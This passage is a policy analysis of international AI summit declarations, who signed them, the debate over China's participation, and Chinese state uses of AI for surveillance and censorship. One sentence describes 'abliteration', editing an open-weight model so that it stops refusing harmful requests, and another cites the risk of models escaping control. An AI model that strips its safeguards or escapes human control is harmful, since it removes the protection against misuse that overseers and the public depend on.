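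Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied with the example of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their hostility. The example shows that rivals can cooperate when both want to keep something dangerous from third parties. But the treaty did not require the Soviet government to treat its own citizens better, so it gives much less reason to expect restraint in Xinjiang.

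It is also unclear how much China agreed to at Bletchley Park. Cuéllar wrote that China had signed a joint commitment on testing models before release. But Velasco and colleagues wrote that all participating governments signed the general declaration, and that a smaller group of leaders agreed on a separate statement on safety testing the next day. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials attended both days but that the hosts did not invite them to a meeting on AI's safety and security risks. If China was outside the testing agreement, it committed to less than Cuéllar suggested.

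Britain may also have given up little by inviting China. It had confined the summit to the safety of frontier AI, so excluding China would not by itself have put surveillance on the agenda. Britain gave up more if it chose that agenda partly to make the meeting acceptable to Beijing.

### Safety from government abuse

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) wants human rights and civil liberties to become a key element of AI safety. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, objects that technology companies use the term "AI safety" for systems that reflect human values and protect human well-being, such as chatbots that do not encourage self-harm. A company can meet this standard while a government uses its model to censor or monitor people.

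ASPI bases its case on research with the Human Rights Foundation into China's use of AI in censorship, policing and prisons. Like China Media Project, it found that Beijing's idea of AI safety includes the security of the regime, so democracies that use "safety" without defining it allow for that meaning. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) warns that democracies must act now or let others define the future of speech.

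Under the proposal, democratic governments would refuse to buy opaque or politically filtered models, require companies to disclose hidden moderation filters, and protect the researchers and journalists who test for them. They would also restrict exports of technology for surveillance and shaping opinion, and require AI suppliers to check their effects on human rights. ASPI would apply much of this at home too, because it thinks companies in open societies could follow the Chinese example if governments let profit alone guide them.

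A wider definition of safety could make safety work less precise. An AI institute can measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but it cannot test whether a police search was lawful, which is usually for courts, parliaments and data-protection authorities to judge. This objection does not defeat the whole proposal, because testers can check for some kinds of abuse directly. For example, they could ask a model the same political questions in several languages and look for missing facts or undisclosed refusals.

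The Chinese government would also be unlikely to accept a definition that condemned its censorship. It might refuse to sign, or insist on wording loose enough to fit both definitions. But most of ASPI's measures do not need China's consent, and its article does not mention the AI summits. Democracies could change their purchasing rules whatever a summit declared. At a summit, the redefinition would mainly work through reputation, by making it harder for a government to call censorship a safety measure unchallenged.

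Defining authoritarian uses of AI would also expose democracies to criticism. A definition that covered Chinese surveillance but excused American number-plate cameras or face recognition in Britain would seem aimed at one country. If it covered all of them, some democratic governments would probably resist it too.

### Summits for shared risks

Another view is that the summits exist to manage dangers that governments share, and that a summit directed against China would lose China's participation. Supporters of this view may consider repression very serious but want governments to address it elsewhere. The most detailed version is in a memo that Velasco and colleagues wrote before the Paris summit. They argue that no other forum concentrates on the most capable AI systems, and they recommend keeping the series focused on these. If the summits took on general problems such as misinformation,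 they could be drawn into older disputes over social media.

The memo proposes dividing future summits into two tracks:

- Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI. A core group would set its agenda and negotiate agreements, with leading AI companies possibly attending as observers. The criteria for joining could include a country's AI capabilities, its experts, its regulations and whether it has jurisdiction over frontier developers.
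- Track 2 would cover the public benefits of advanced AI and its wider effects on society. The host would set the agenda and invite a broader range of countries.

The memo suggests that Track 1 include the EU and 15 countries, among them China, India, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, but not Russia. It also recommends a small permanent staff, technical meetings between the annual summits, and choosing hosts two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together so that promises made at one summit stay on the agenda of the next.

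Much of this design reflects a wish to keep China involved. Velasco and colleagues prefer neutral venues and warn that China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the international network of AI institutes, to which it does not belong. Velasco's co-authors include researchers from Beijing and Shanghai as well as Google DeepMind staff, although the memo states that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

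The two tracks have a serious drawback for critics who care mainly about repression. Surveillance would fit most naturally under the effects on society in Track 2, while the memo would concentrate political declarations on Track 1. China would also help set the Track 1 agenda and could try to keep its own policing off it. A defender could reply that an agreement on catastrophic risks requires this compromise, and that the same governments can criticise China at the UN or sanction it.

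The prediction that China would walk out is plausible, but it is untested because no summit has put forward a text that condemns a government for using AI against its citizens. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry has objected to political divisions in AI. Rather than walk out, China might stay and refuse to sign, as it did at both the civilian and the military AI summits in Seoul.

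*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious reform. AI institutes would first evaluate frontier models together, and governments would use the summits to develop common safeguards. An international AI agency would then monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met the safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

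Unlike the summits, Belfield's plan includes something valuable to withhold from a government that breaks its word. It assumes that frontier AI will continue to need huge numbers of scarce chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for it. It would also not restrict simpler policing systems such as Xinjiang's. China might reject the plan as an extension of American chip controls. At Bletchley Park, its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to those controls.

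Switzerland could adopt parts of either proposal for the 2027 summit. But the Swiss minister Albert Rösti has called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). This suggests a broad meeting, though it could still include a small negotiating group.

### What China gains from governance forums

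Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China uses discussions of AI governance to win legitimacy and markets. Since 2023 it has proposed a global governance initiative, a plan to help other countries develop AI skills, and a global action plan. These proposals appeal to developing countries by promising inclusion and development. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's participation may be mostly for show but think it improves China's reputation either way.

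State media offer some direct evidence that China treats an invitation as a sign of its importance. Before the Bletchley Park summit, Global Times quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University as saying the meeting would suffer a huge blow, and might lose all significance, if China did not come. Shen also said that Sunak was using the summit to raise Britain's international status. Hosts and guests both seek prestige from these events, so prestige alone does not show that China has gained more than its rivals.

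Wong and Fedasiuk focus mainly on what happens after the meetings. A government might buy Chinese equipment and models because they are cheap, take advice from Chinese consultants, and then adopt Chinese-style rules, such as audits of training data and registers of approved algorithms, because they suit the equipment. Chinese products would already comply, so more of them would sell, which would spread the rules further.

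An American company entering such a country would have to build a special version of its model, comply and suppress answers about events that Beijing finds inconvenient, or else stay out of the market. Wong and Fedasiuk compare this with Google's experience in China. Google launched a censored search service there in 2006 and withdrew in 2010. It later tried to return but abandoned the attempt when its employees protested.

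Other researchers agree about China's aims. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from May 2026 describes a Chinese effort, with support from developing countries, to rewrite global AI norms to suit Beijing's authoritarian interests while Washington withdraws from the processes that set those norms. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation that follows Chinese policy, also finds that China consistently promotes a state-centred idea of governance abroad.

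There is less evidence that China has influenced other countries' AI rules than that it intends to. Wong and Fedasiuk mention plans for joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and the translation of Chinese standards for South-East Asian countries. Most of the costs they describe would arise only if many more countries adopted Chinese-style rules. As a preview, they cite the EU, where Apple delayed several AI features because of the bloc's digital markets law. But that example shows that any unfamiliar regulation can be expensive for American companies, including rules made by a democracy. Higher compliance costs are a different harm from the spread of censorship, and may matter little to a reader who is worried about Uyghurs.

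The AI summits may also matter less here than other forums. Their declarations contain few technical rules that a ministry could copy. Meanwhile, China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Excluding China from the Geneva summit would not stop that work and might encourage it.

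Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in governance forums and compete for influence, working with countries such as Japan, India and Britain that are developing their own approaches. They do not recommend exclusion. Their proposal is close in practice to Cuéllar's, though he hoped to reduce risk and they hope to preserve an American lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes the goal of preserving that lead, arguing that the idea of a race with China may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities and is undermining international cooperation.

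### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Some of these arguments depend on facts that researchers could investigate, even if a clear answer would take years.

| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can China keep cooperation on shared risks separate from its rivalry with the United States? | Whether technical talks survive new export controls or a military crisis |
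| Would China leave a summit that condemned the use of AI against citizens? | How it responded to a draft text that did so |
| Does attending summits improve China's standing? | Opinion surveys and UN votes in other countries, allowing for the effects of trade and aid |
| Do governance forums spread Chinese-style rules? | Whether countries active in the forums adopt such rules more often than countries that only buy Chinese equipment |

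People who agree about how China would behave can still disagree about whether a summit is a tool for solving particular problems or a public statement of common values. Suppose everyone knew that China would help to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, but only at summits that did not mention Xinjiang. Someone who prioritises catastrophic risks might accept this, particularly if criticism of Xinjiang could continue elsewhere. Someone else would refuse, believing that governments should never discuss "safe AI" with a government while ignoring what it does to its own people.

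Many governments have another priority, which is building up their countries' AI capacity. In the consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank this first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A developing country may come to a summit for computing power and training, and see both catastrophic risk and Chinese surveillance as other people's priorities.

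### Wide membership and demanding texts

Velasco and colleagues describe a trade-off involved in most of these arguments. An open summit has more legitimacy, but a large and varied group finds it harder to agree on anything concrete. They present this as a lesson from other international bodies and do not test it on the AI summits.

The reasoning is simple if every participant has to sign. Suppose each government has a limit, *d*, which is the most demanding text it would accept. The agreed text can be no more demanding than the lowest of these limits:

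*D* ≤ min(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ)

If three governments will accept texts of strength up to 8, 6 and 5 on a ten-point scale, the strongest text they can agree on is a 5. A fourth government with a limit of 2 would lower that maximum to 2, while one with a limit of 9 would leave it at 5. As long as each government's limit is fixed, adding members can weaken the strongest possible text but cannot strengthen it.

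Real negotiations are less rigid. A host can let one government abstain and keep the stronger wording for the others. It can also offer something in return for a more demanding commitment, as Belfield proposes with chips. What a government will accept may also depend on who else signs. The United States might accept a duty to test models if Chinese companies had to do the same, and reject it if it applied only to American companies. In that case, including China would make a more demanding text possible. The least willing government is also not necessarily authoritarian. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* describes the United States as open to voluntary coordination at a time when great powers are refusing constraints from above.

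The hypothesis also conflicts with what the reputation route requires. Condemnation carries more weight when most countries join it, but getting them to sign may require a text that condemns very little. A small group of democracies can agree on stricter rules, but China can dismiss those as the rules of a hostile bloc.

Researchers can use the diplomatic record to test whether wider membership has made summit texts less demanding. They could judge how demanding a text is by looking for specific duties, deadlines, a way to check compliance, and any mention of abuse by governments, rather than by how impressive the language sounds. Comparing only Bletchley Park with New Delhi would be misleading, because the hosts, their aims and the American administration all changed between the two summits. Cause and effect could also be reversed. A host might write a vague text for its own reasons, and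 more countries might then sign because it required little of them.

Comparisons within a single summit avoid some of these problems. At both Bletchley Park and Seoul, a small group of leaders and a larger group of governments produced separate texts within a day or so of each other. If the hypothesis is right, the smaller groups should have accepted more specific duties. If their texts are just as vague, the number of governments is probably not the cause of the vagueness.

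## The diplomatic record: who signed what, and what the texts say

Since 2023, governments have endorsed five main texts on the safety and governance of AI, and companies have made their own promises. Four of the government texts come from the AI summits. The fifth, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, comes from a separate meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in November 2026. The number of countries endorsing each text ranges from six to ninety, so comparing them is a rough test of whether texts get weaker as more governments join.

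The British government published the full texts of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the Paris statement with a list of its signers. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists the endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the wording of the Paris Call.

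| Text | Signers | US | China | Russia | Surveillance or repression | Democratic values | Human rights | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
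| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at launch | 9 companies | 1 company | None | No | No | No | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 countries, with international bodies and other organisations | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Excluded |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No heading | No heading | No heading | No heading |
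| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries on every list, 9 on the longest; 9 or 10 companies | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

"No heading" means that none of the New Delhi Declaration's seven headings deals with the subject.

### What a signature is evidence of

Governments "signed" these texts only in a loose sense. The British page lists the countries "represented" at Bletchley Park, the Seoul text is in the name of leaders who had "gathered" there, and India counts endorsements. No parliament had to ratify the texts. Each text shows the wording that a particular group of governments would accept together on a particular date.

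China accepted a reference to protecting human rights in 2023 and again in 2025, and critics can quote both texts to it. But agreeing to this language is not evidence that a government has changed its conduct, and any change would be hard to trace because the texts describe so few acts that an outsider could check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety plan by a certain date, but the signers never agreed on which uses of AI would violate human rights.

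A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature, because governments generally dislike standing apart from a summit's final document. It still needs an explanation, since two governments may refuse the same text for opposite reasons, as happened in Paris.

### Human rights at Bletchley Park, democratic values in Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights three times, all in its first three paragraphs. The third mention appears in a long list of issues needing attention, including privacy, fairness and bias, on which the governments mainly welcomed work already under way in other forums. Their own agenda covered only frontier AI, and committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of its risks and developing national policies to address them. It therefore had no item under which a government could raise police surveillance, although a government could still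 cite the declaration's principles.

The wording on risk has a similar gap. Governments traced the dangers of frontier models to intentional misuse and to failures of "alignment with human intent", without specifying whose intent counts. A face-recognition system that finds every protester the police are looking for is aligned with the intent of its operators. The reference to misuse could cover such a system, but only if the signers regarded the policing as misuse, which the police ministry would not.

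Governments also agreed twice that their approaches could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Diplomats often use such clauses so that countries with different legal systems can cooperate. This one also allows a government to treat its own surveillance laws as the applicable framework.

In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". No other text in the table refers to democratic values. The group did not include China or the Gulf monarchies that had joined the Bletchley Declaration. It was not limited to long-established liberal democracies, though, since it included Singapore, where one party has governed since independence.

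The Seoul Declaration requires little of the leaders who agreed to it. They "affirm", "recognise", "support" and "advocate", and set no deadlines. In the most concrete passage, they support the creation of AI institutes and links between them, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported as an agreement to launch an international network. They mention democratic values in the same sentence as digital divides and the UN's development goals. They do not identify any way a government might use AI to threaten democratic values.

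Ministers from a larger group, 27 countries and the EU, agreed on a separate statement the next day. It gave examples of severe risks, which made it more specific about danger than the leaders' text, though the leaders had agreed on stronger words about values. The two texts are unusually easy to compare because the host, the week and the American administration were the same. At Bletchley Park the smaller group produced the more practical text, on testing models before release. Two summits are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a bigger group does not always write the vaguer document.

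### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Nine were American, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, with Zhipu the only Chinese company.

Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a framework explaining all this before the Paris summit in February 2025. This was the closest thing in the record to an enforceable promise, because anyone could see which companies missed the deadline, and several did. Outsiders cannot tell from a published framework whether a company would abandon a profitable model, and they would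 probably find out only if a model crossed a threshold.

The commitments do little about authoritarian exploitation of AI. No company promised to refuse a customer, and a model that worked reliably for a secret police force could pass every test. The companies also treated their home governments as trusted partners that could advise on thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish. This gives public officials some oversight of private developers when the company is American or British, but for Zhipu it means telling the Chinese government more about what its models can do.

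### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Its signers wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, study AI's effects on jobs and make AI environmentally sustainable. Safety gets one short paragraph, in which they commended the earlier summits and noted companies' voluntary commitments. Human rights come up more often, and the signers also mentioned the risks of AI to "information integrity", which is the closest they came to mentioning influence operations.

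A note at the top limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", which, according to the note, was also the approach of the earlier summits. This limit excludes missiles and targeting systems but does not obviously exclude ordinary policing, so the signers could have named surveillance while staying within it.

Published counts of the signers vary. Digital Watch lists 57 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia, along with international bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64. The difference probably depends on whether the count includes only governments or also bodies such as the UN and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework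 in progress* says their absence weakened the statement.

Britain cited its national interest for not signing the statement. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Some observers suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to the new American administration. The official explanation neither confirms nor rules this out, but it is consistent with Britain's decision later that week to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

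The American government objected for the opposite reason. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity and that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. That view gave the administration little reason to sign a text promoting more international governance, inclusion and sustainability. Vance was also more explicit about authoritarian governments than the statement was, accusing foreign adversaries of using AI to watch people and censor speech and warning other countries against partnering with them.

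At the summit, a government that rejected the joint text directly criticized authoritarian uses of AI, while China signed the text, including its references to human rights. The signatures alone therefore give a misleading picture of which of the two governments raised the subject of authoritarian uses.

### Counting the endorsers in New Delhi

Reported endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration range from 88 to 92 because the list kept growing. The Indian government announced 88 on 21 February 2026, at the end of the summit. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined.

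Two official lists match neither figure. The one from the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 entries and omits Colombia and Costa Rica. The foreign ministry's list includes both and has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). The simplest explanation is that the embassy copied the list while countries were still joining and that Colombia joined last. The best figures are therefore 88 at the close of the summit, 91 on 24 February and 92 on the ministry's fullest list, which has no clear date.

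The declaration's endorsers include the United States, China, Iran and Israel, as well as Russia and Ukraine, which were at war. The undemanding wording made it easier for adversaries to endorse the same text. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, lists the declaration's main subjects as wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills.

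The declaration also stresses respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Many developing countries want this language because they fear depending on foreign technology companies. But governments accused of repression have long invoked sovereignty to reject outside criticism of how they treat their own citizens. If a critic cited the declaration against surveillance in Xinjiang, Beijing could cite its sovereignty language in response.

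The United States refused to endorse the Paris declaration, but a year later the same administration endorsed a text whose principles were voluntary and centred on growth and access. Its refusal in Paris was therefore not a rejection of summit declarations in general. China endorsed both texts.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Macron's meeting took place on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers attended, in person or by video. Official lists of the governments that signed the resulting declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The version on Government.nl, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

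News reports from the evening of 10 November, including Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and Nichols (2026), *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, still gave the number as six. Britain certainly took part, but 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) does not mention a signature, only what the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the other leaders about international cooperation, the AI Security Institute and Britain's plans for its G20 presidency. Canada noted that the declaration was still open to endorsements and that it was updating the list, so the other three may have joined late. The signatures of the six countries on both lists, including Bahrain, are well established, but the others need confirmation from their own governments.

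The lists of companies differ as well. Canada's has ten names, while the Dutch one has nine, leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. In the Dutch copy and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. Canada's copy omits "verification", the word for checking whether anyone has done what they promised.

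The Paris Call contains more specific duties than any of the summit declarations. Its signers agreed to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format;
- share timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI;
- give whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation.

Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They accepted outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, which leaves each company considerable room to decide which tests to allow. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

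The dangers the text describes are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control. It also covers "abliteration", which means editing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Police or intelligence agencies could use abliteration as easily as criminals could, but the text does not discuss who might want to. It does not mention human rights or democracy. Bahrain, where the king appoints the government, could sign without accepting any limit on what its security services do with AI.

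Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, although both companies had made the Seoul commitments. The Paris Call also cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which leaders from more than twenty countries had issued on 21 September to demand stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. France had not signed that earlier appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Governments are evidently choosing between overlapping declarations, so a government's absence from one of them may be weak evidence of its views.

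### Does a wider membership go with a thinner text?

The record gives some support to the idea that texts with more government signatories are thinner, if "thinner" means having fewer specific duties. The Paris Call has the fewest government signatories and the most detailed duties, while the New Delhi Declaration has the most and rests on voluntary principles. The other three texts fall somewhere between and would be hard to rank.

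Timing could explain some of this. The two summit texts with the most signers were also the latest, and by then the hosts wanted to talk about development and Washington had turned against global rules. The Paris Call helps to separate size from date because it is the most recent text and has the fewest governments. Its detail shows that governments had not simply lost interest in specific promises by 2026. But it also followed a series of incidents in which AI agents tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully, and Nichols links these to political leaders' growing concern. A larger group meeting in November might also have agreed on more than governments did in February.

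Larger groups did not consistently sign texts with less about human rights and democracy. The smallest group's text left out both, while the text signed by ten countries and the EU included both. Two much larger groups, both including China, signed texts that included human rights.

The UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI is a stronger counterexample. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in March 2024, and the leaders in Seoul welcomed it two months later. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. None of the small groups agreed on anything so direct. The UN's 193 members and its established body of human rights law, whose language diplomats can reuse, may have made this call easier to accept. Like the summit texts, the resolution is non-binding and leaves out military AI.

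Which governments take part seems to matter more than how many. The only reference to democratic values comes from a leaders' meeting that did not include China. The subject of a meeting also makes a difference. The Paris Call came from a meeting about the safety of frontier models, and its text stays close to that subject. Nothing suggests that Bahrain removed references to human rights from it.

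The Seoul leaders' text is the most discouraging item in the table for critics who want the summits to confront repression. The leaders mentioned democracy but not surveillance, even though China and Russia were absent. One possible reason is that police in several of their countries use face recognition or number-plate cameras. Another is that their officials saw the summit as a place to discuss AI models. In either case, excluding China would not have been enough to get surveillance into the text.

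### Military AI and the REAIM summits

Governments have held three REAIM summits on military AI. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest "call to action". About as many, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024.

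The third meeting took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its final document, and that the United States and China declined. The document set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that endorsed it.

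Both China and the United States have refused to sign texts on military AI, so authoritarian government is at most part of the explanation for resistance to such rules. Delegates in Spain told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear that an adversary will not observe them. Each would be safer if all accepted the limits, but each has a reason to hold back if it expects others to hold back.

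The REAIM record also shows the trade-off between membership and content. The organisers kept adding detail rather than weakening the text, and the number of endorsers fell to about half. The countries that left include the two with the most advanced AI. Their absence does not prove that either intends to break the principles, but it leaves other governments with no recent promise to hold them to.

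### The UN dialogue and China's own forums

The UN General Assembly created another forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025. It is open to every member state and covers only non-military AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue does not work towards a declaration for governments to sign, so a group of governments could speak there in its own name without anyone's permission, whereas China can object to a sentence in a summit's joint text.

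Switzerland's minister, Albert Rösti, named arbitrary surveillance as a threat in a statement on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition. About forty countries backed the statement, roughly a fifth of the UN's membership. The United States was once a leading member of the coalition but announced in January 2026 that it was leaving. The statement names the problem more clearly than any summit declaration has, but it has less political backing and is not binding. Its main value may be as a draft for the Geneva summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. If the summit's text omits this language, critics will be able to ask why, since about forty countries have already accepted it.

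China has meanwhile built forums in which it sets the agenda. The oldest is the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every year since 2018, which combines a trade fair with diplomatic meetings. It has gained some recognition from Western governments. The signers of the 2025 Paris statement, including France, Germany and Japan, listed that year's conference among the milestones they looked forward to. At the 2025 conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization. Unlike a declaration, its founding agreement creates a membership body that can keep producing texts between conferences.

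Sovereignty and development are central to the Chinese proposals. The action plan China released at the 2025 conference lists respect for sovereignty among its basic principles. This overlaps with the New Delhi Declaration but does not show that China shaped India's text. India is China's rival and has its own long attachment to sovereignty, which many other countries share.

China's texts do address some authoritarian uses of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also urges major powers to be prudent in developing military AI. Its language on influence operations is more explicit than anything in the Bletchley Park or Seoul declarations. But the principle of sovereignty that rules out interference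 abroad also shields what a government does at home, so the initiative offers nothing to a Uyghur whom the police have selected for detention. Other governments can still compare China's operations abroad with the standard it set in the initiative.

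## Observed uses of AI by China and Russia, set against summit commitments

Chinese police forces, prosecutors and prisons have been adding large language models to their surveillance and case-management systems since 2023. Operators in Russia and China have used American chatbots to write propaganda for foreign readers.

Much of the evidence about the Chinese systems comes from documents that officials and companies publish. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, collected procurement notices, company filings, job advertisements and state media reports, and tested several Chinese models. The Human Rights Foundation paid for this research, on which ASPI based its call for a wider definition of AI safety. Police forces and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, so the documents are better evidence of what the government wants from AI than of how well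 it works.

### Police, courts and prisons in China

Chinese cities have built platforms known as "city brains" to get facial recognition matches to police officers quickly enough for them to act. In 2020, a newspaper of the Ministry of Public Security reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

Chinese authorities began using language models more recently. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to help process the city's data. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. The bureau in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues consider these uses of generative AI to be at an early stage, so the authorities probably still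 rely mostly on older face-recognition technology.

The evidence about Shanghai's courts is better because two academics gained inside access to the 206 System. iFlytek built this platform, which has combined data from police, prosecutors and courts since 2019. The academics found that its recommendations on arrest, bail and detention drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not fully disclose its data, models or accuracy, so a defence lawyer would struggle to challenge a mistake.

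Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models, including DeepSeek in March 2025. Prosecutors have to explain why and fill in an approval form if they want to drop a case that the model recommends prosecuting, or to propose probation where it recommends prison. In both cases, the extra paperwork falls on a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model.

AI can hardly raise China's conviction rate, which is already above 99 per cent. It is more likely to affect who is jailed before trial and the length of sentences. Ryan and colleagues do not measure either effect. They conclude that AI worsens existing threats to defendants more than it creates new ones.

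Some Chinese prisons use AI to predict behaviour. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' personal characteristics, communications, family background and risk assessments, and to plan how to manage the prisoners. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face-recognition roll call flags prisoners who seem angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. The system could also flag prisoners whose expressions it has misread.

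### Censorship and minority languages

China's national standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of questions on censored subjects and fewer than 5 per cent of questions on permitted ones. A companion set of test questions classes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. An AI institute might measure refusals of bomb-making requests in much the same way, so a high refusal rate is reassuring only if we know which questions the model refuses.

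Ryan and colleagues tested whether the limits also apply to pictures. They showed six models 160 photographs on twelve sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and Uyghur protests, along with less sensitive pictures for comparison. They asked for descriptions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times. Four of the models were Chinese, and the other two were GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

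Alibaba's Qwen model answered far more requests about sensitive pictures when an American provider hosted it. Through Alibaba's own international service, it answered fewer than 30 per cent. On the American provider's servers, it answered 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in traditional Chinese. Alibaba's service mostly returned error messages from a filter around the model. On the American servers, the refusals came from the model itself, which suggests that some of the censorship is in its trained parameters.

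Zhipu's GLM model returned nothing for pictures of Communist Party leaders or Uyghur protests when used through Zhipu's own service, but it answered nearly every request when run on American servers.

The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers told each model its name and developer, which may have made it more cautious. They did not test servers in China, where access requires a Chinese phone number or a business account. DeepSeek's vague descriptions may have reflected a weak model, and ChatGPT also moderated some of its answers. These weaknesses do not easily explain why the same model answered far more often on American servers.

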